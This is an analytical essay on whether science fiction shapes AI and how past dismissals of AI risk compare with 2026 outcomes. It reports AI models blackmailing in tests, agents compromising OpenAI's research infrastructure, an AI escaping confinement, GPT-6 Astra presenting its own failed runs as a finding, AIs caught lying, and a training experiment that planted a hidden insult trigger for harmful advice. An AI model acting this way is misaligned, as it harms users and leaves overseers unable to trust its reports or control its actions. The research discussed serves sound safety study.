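Churchill's orange-sized bomb was a lucky guess in one respect, because the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb was about nine centimeters wide. The whole weapon, however, weighed more than four tons. A reader looking for prophecy could count the size of the core as a correct prediction and ignore the weight of the weapon.

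John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) describes a "tapeworm", a program that spreads through a computer network and that nobody can remove. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto borrowed the name for programs that spread across a network to use idle computers. In 1982 they described leaving a small worm running overnight and finding about a hundred crashed machines in the morning. Brunner supplied the word "worm", but the engineer Bob Thomas had already written Creeper, a program that moved from computer to computer, in 1971.

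This kind of influence often goes unrecorded. In *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science*, Kevin Kelly bets that if scientists were honest, their papers would be full of footnotes to novels. If he is right, some famous predictions came true because inventors followed them, so anyone counting a novelist's correct predictions should ask whether the inventor had read the book. Even an inventor who had read it may not have copied it. Szilard had read Wells but did not get his method for a chain reaction from him.

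A device's popularity in fiction makes it slightly more likely to exist someday, since engineers who love a story may try to build what is in it. But their enthusiasm can't make the device possible. The rocket pioneers grew up on Verne but had to abandon his cannon, and generations of readers have wanted antigravity without getting it. Popularity in fiction also doesn't make natural dangers, such as asteroid impacts, any more likely.

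### Stories in the training data

Stories might affect AI without any engineer deciding to copy them. Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. The text includes novels about murderous computers and serious warnings about AI. A model might learn from these how AIs behave, then act the same way when told that it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment ("misalignment" is behavior that goes against what the developers intended). If it happens, people can learn something about language models from the scary stories.

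Anthropic thinks this explains the blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues write in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the company's model Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a public statement quoted in Vermes's *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason* (2026), the company blamed internet text more broadly. Vermes suggested that a critic might ask why the company didn't take responsibility instead of blaming everything people have written.

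The company's evidence is indirect. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if it was falling back on a stock character. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about admirable AIs, which were not specifically about blackmail, and on documents about the principles Claude should follow. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But this reduction doesn't identify the cause of the blackmail, because a remedy can work without supplying something whose absence caused the problem, as aspirin does for headaches.

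*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause more directly by comparing four small models that differed only in the text about AI they were trained on. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers filtered out most text about AI, including text about fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then gave every model thousands of questions, each with one good and one misaligned answer, such as whether the model should make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

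| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers on subjects the invented documents covered | Misaligned answers on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give the misaligned answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The documents about bad AIs also made no difference on subjects they hadn't covered. The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted after all the models had gone through the same assistant training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on good examples gave the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one. The model trained on extra documents about bad AIs also ended up better than the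 ordinary one.

These results are weak evidence about fiction in particular. The filter removed news and research about AI along with the novels, so the drop from 45% to 31% could be due to any of them. Tice and colleagues also tried long stories about virtuous AIs, which worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents may have done better because they resembled the test questions.

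The effect also seems to fade in more capable models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which a model about the size of the company's o4-mini was trained on some of the same documents and then trained in reasoning. On the original questions, the model that had read about bad AIs still did worst, but by a smaller margin. In most of the more realistic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, the documents about good and bad AIs made no consistent difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones.

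Later training can overturn what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about imaginary shipping dispatchers who follow a charter instead of maximizing profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

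This fits the argument in AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that a model's later training matters more than the text it is first trained on. The group has an interest in the answer, because it writes scenarios about dangerous AI, and Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on its scenario *AI 2027*. The group cites an Anthropic experiment in which documents claiming that Claude cheats made a model cheat more, until further training removed most of the effect. It also considers the effect of any single new story negligible, which is surely right for a model trained on hundreds of billions of words.

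A few stories can affect a model much more if they come at the end of training. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that had already finished its assistant training, on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, but never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

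Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* used stories in which helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another. The model, this time Kimi-K2.6, picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. If ordinary fiction works the same way, a polite assistant may learn less from a murderous robot than from a kindly doctor who poisons a patient, and filtering stories about such robots out of the training data would not help much. But the experiment's stories had hardly any plot, and the model read thousands of them in a row with no safety training afterward. A novel among billions of other pages would have far less influence.

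## Claims about AI that were called science fiction

People now raise the science-fiction objection mostly against claims about AI. Some well-known dismissals are old enough to compare with what happened. The claims are about capability (what AI will be able to do), timing (when it will be able to do it), misbehavior (whether it will act against its instructions) and catastrophe (whether it will kill a large part of humanity). Critics have often rejected one kind of claim while accepting another, so it matters which claim each critic denied.

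### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most famous comparison in an interview with the media outlet Fusion. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed the interview on February 27 of that year, and the text survives as Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he ignored the danger of AI turning evil for the same reason he ignored overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but it was "not productive to work on" yet. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

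Ng repeated the comparison in a Quora answer, republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. There he applied it to "AI evil superintelligence" and added that people had not even landed on Mars. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he applied it to "killer robots". Fortune (2016) reported that he accepted robots might someday be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to others forming committees to study the problem, but he did not want to join one.

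Ng therefore didn't rule out the danger, but he dismissed the idea that it was near and worth working on early. His comparison also depends on the danger arriving slowly. If 1,000 settlers landed on Mars and their numbers grew by 2% a year, they would need about 700 years to reach a billion, so people would have centuries of notice. The comparison doesn't help to establish whether people will have that much notice with AI.

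### What LeCun and Marcus denied

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea that AI threatens human existence "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He reasoned that the fear of AI taking over the world is "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. He had made the same argument on a podcast a few weeks earlier, saying that machines smarter than people would not necessarily want to control them, according to Adhikary (2023) in *'Completely ridiculous'*.

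LeCun also thought that AI had a long way to go. Citi Newsroom reported his example of a system that can pass the bar exam but can't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. He concluded that researchers were missing "something really big" needed to reach even a dog's intelligence. Yet he expected computers to eventually become more intelligent than people. When The Wall Street Journal asked him in 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied "complete B.S.," according to TechSpot.

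LeCun's main objection was thus to catastrophe. Progress in mathematics does not answer it, and neither would a robot that could load a dishwasher.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the AI progress in mathematics that followed. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

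| Kind of claim | A dismissal | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Marcus on Schmidt's forecast about mathematics: "pure fantasy" | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics but still does poorly at open-ended research |
| Timing | Ng: AI may turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years | Progress has been faster than most forecasters expected, but several prominent predictions missed their dates |
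| Misbehavior | LeCun: fear of a takeover projects human nature onto machines | Developers have published cases of agents acting against their instructions |
| Catastrophe | LeCun: "preposterously ridiculous" | It has not happened, and experts still disagree about whether it will |

### Thirty years of mathematics in two

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Each of those problems carried a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

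Benjamin Todd, who reports the survey, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In October 2026 he compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. Three of the formal forecasts he made as a member of a forecasting panel fell within the range he had given, and the two misses were both much too cautious. He thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high.

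| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
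| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The general public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting political events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did somewhat better.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but he wasn't sure this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When models steadily improve, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. If someone sees scores of 2% and 4% and expects 6% next, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

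He was wrong about mathematics for another reason. FrontierMath problems have known answers, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving them and finding something new. That doubt was reasonable in 2025, but the gap turned out to be small.

Todd's comparison covers only a short period and relatively few forecasts, mostly about things that are easy to measure. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy. The results are still strong evidence against Marcus's dismissal, because they concern the capability he was talking about.

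### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders made the opposite mistake, though Todd thinks it was small. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

A less generous count comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that grades what it considers the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and two others for 2025, that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.)

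Five predictions are too few for a base rate, and someone picked them because they were attention-grabbing. They still show how the choice of forecasts affects the result. Todd's examples are mostly estimates by people trying to be accurate, while the website's are bold public statements by famous people who were often selling something.

Some of these failed predictions were also right about what would happen but wrong about when. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) states that before June 2026 the company's agents ran for less total time than its researchers worked, and that by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. Altman was wrong about 2025, but anyone who had dismissed the idea as fantasy would have been wrong a year later.

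*AI 2027*, the most famous story about fast AI progress, did better than most ordinary forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, in which AI advances explosively. That estimate comes from the scenario's own publisher and covers only the early part of the story. The revenue figures don't depend on the publisher's judgment, and they show that the scenario's projection was too low. It projected that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year.

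### What the agents still get wrong

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

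The agents probably improved, but researchers also changed what they asked them to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports success rates ranging from 79% for checking on training runs to 25% for writing the complex code that runs finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, and the share of checking rose from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from about 36% to 52% even if the agents got no better at either task.

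Independent evidence suggests that AI is making research faster. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But METR's estimate does not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic kept out of the published version much of what METR had considered most useful.

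In October, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its employees (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that a person who handed in any of this work would have had to redo at least part of it.

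Partial success can be worth little. For example, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who relied on the report without checking the setup would have learned something false.

Newer models fell short too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. The six included the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

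That result is a little less damning than it sounds. Epoch had earlier dropped a task, making a basic chart, because a model could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a tester removes tasks once models can do them, the remaining list will always consist of tasks that models fail. This is selection on the outcome, though it is sensible for a group that wants to know what its staff still have to do.

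The results from mathematics and from Epoch are compatible. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof, but checking whether a research plan is worth following is much harder. The 2026 evidence therefore refutes the claim that AI could not make discoveries, but it gives some support to doubts that AI can do a researcher's whole job.

### When agents disobey

Developers have published cases of their own agents acting against instructions. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI said it shut down part of its training system and paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, while it strengthened its safeguards.

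These cases count against Ng's claim that it was too early to do anything useful about AI turning evil, because companies now have specific failures to study and prevent. They don't show that any AI is evil, since a system can break a rule without malice. They also weaken LeCun's argument without refuting it. He may be right that machines have no human desire to dominate, but a system that ignores its limits for some other reason can still harm people, whether or not it learned that behavior from stories.

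People can also easily read too much into an agent's behavior. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write *AI 2027*, as saying that researchers had caught AIs lying and were "pretty sure" the AIs knew that what they said was false. Anyone can verify that a statement is false, but the claim that a model knew it was false requires further evidence.

Some critics have responded by changing which claims they call science fiction. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and programmer who is suing several AI companies, discusses a newspaper article's hypothetical scenario in which AIs hack their way out of confinement and then design a deadly virus. He considers the escape plausible and says that such things are already happening. But he still complains that predictions of catastrophe are rooted in "sci-fi scenarios", which he thinks frighten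 people without suggesting realistic policies.

Butterick can reasonably accept one step of a story and doubt the next. In 2024 he warned that a failure to make AI do what people intend was more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malicious AI was. But his example shows how what gets called science fiction can change. An AI breaking out of confinement was a standard science-fiction plot, and once it had happened, the label applied only to the steps that hadn't happened yet.

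### Does progress make catastrophe more likely?

People who fear a catastrophe often treat rapid progress as a reason for alarm. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the acceleration of AI research was creating new dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also wrote that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day of human work. This overstates the evidence, because OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not how much useful research they produced.

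The argument for taking the remaining warnings seriously is that critics also dismissed the earlier ones. If people were wrong to call AI mathematicians a fantasy, they may also be wrong about catastrophe, much as Chivers's layperson could not safely dismiss atomic bombs. The reply is that solving equations is different from killing people, so success at the first is not evidence of the second.

An example with invented numbers helps show that both arguments are partly right. Suppose that in 2024 someone thought there was a 60% chance that AI would stall, a 36% chance that it would advance without causing a catastrophe, and a 4% chance that it would advance and cause one. Suppose also that progress as fast as that of 2026 had a 10% chance of happening if AI was going to stall later, and an 80% chance in either of the other two cases.

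| Future | Chance before | Chance of progress like that of 2026 | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| AI advances without a catastrophe | 36% | 80% | 76% |
| AI advances and causes a catastrophe | 4% | 80% | 8% |

The chance of a catastrophe has doubled because it is now much less likely that AI will stay too weak to cause one. But an advance without a catastrophe is still nine times as likely as an advance with one, as it was before. People who felt safe because they thought AI would never amount to much now have strong evidence against their view, but the progress is no evidence against those who expected AI to advance and felt safe for other reasons.

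Published cases of AI misbehavior could change the ratio of nine to one, but it is hard to say by how much. If they were 1.5 times as likely in a future with a catastrophe as in one without, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from about 8% to about 12%. But people would also expect to see such cases if developers were finding problems early and fixing them, so the cases might be about as likely in a future without a catastrophe, or even more likely.

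### The argument from bottlenecks

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are among those whose views are consistent with fast progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, 2026, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its capabilities will.

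Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but every drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. Enthusiasts who expect AI to soon cure nearly all diseases ignore the trials, while skeptics cite them but don't consider how to shorten them. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether people could speed up the trials without making them less safe.

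They complain that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore such bottlenecks. Both groups imagine a superintelligence that nothing in society can hold back, and disagree only about whether to welcome it. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly objected to treating AI as a separate species. They used "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also changed the world.

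The argument that bottlenecks will slow AI's effects is more convincing for benefits than for harms. A company can't sell a drug until regulators approve it, but an AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone's approval. OpenAI's agents compromised its infrastructure before the company had released the models it was training. Slow institutions would also take longer to respond to such harms.

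Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on bottlenecks alone. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can depend entirely on making each model safe or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They call for many kinds of defense and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They accept that AI can be dangerous, but their plan depends on the damage from any one failure being limited enough to recover from, which people who fear extinction deny.

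Other critics object to the vocabulary. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) attributes both the panic over rogue machines and the utopian promises to broken metaphors that misdirect public concern. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender argues that the term lumps together unrelated technologies, such as chess programs and systems that predict protein shapes, and that people who speak of thinking machines take advantage of their audience's familiarity with science fiction.

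Bender's point is a good reason to ask which system a warning is about. We learn nothing about whether a coding agent will follow instructions by studying a program that predicts protein shapes. But the strongest evidence of 2026 concerns particular models doing particular tasks, and it does not depend on the term "artificial intelligence".

### What would change their minds

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can soon automate AI research, because they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They tested this by asking leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. They plan to repeat the test with better models. If reviewers began accepting such papers regularly, the chasm would be closing, and a rapid acceleration would be more plausible.

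But that result would be about capability, so they could accept it and still expect society to adapt. Evidence against the rest of their position would have to come from outside the laboratory. For example, AI might transform a heavily regulated field within a year or two, or an AI failure might cause severe damage despite several layers of working defenses.

People who expect a catastrophe should worry less if several generations of more capable models misbehaved less often, in real use as well as in tests. Outside investigators would have to confirm this, because a company could also report fewer cases by not looking as hard for them. A tested method for keeping a self-improving AI under control would be even better evidence. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, although it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If agents kept failing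 at open-ended research long after that date, people would have less reason to fear a sudden acceleration.

LeCun's view depends more on why systems misbehave than on how capable they are. It would be much less plausible if agents doing many unrelated jobs tried to gain control over people even when control didn't help them do the job. If investigators traced nearly every case of misbehavior to ambiguous instructions or badly designed training, that would support his view, although the systems might still be dangerous.

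Another year without a catastrophe should not change anyone's mind much, just as the lack of a large asteroid impact in recorded history is little reason to doubt the danger of asteroids. Some warnings do include dates, though. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Because he said "could", reaching 2031 safely would not prove him wrong.
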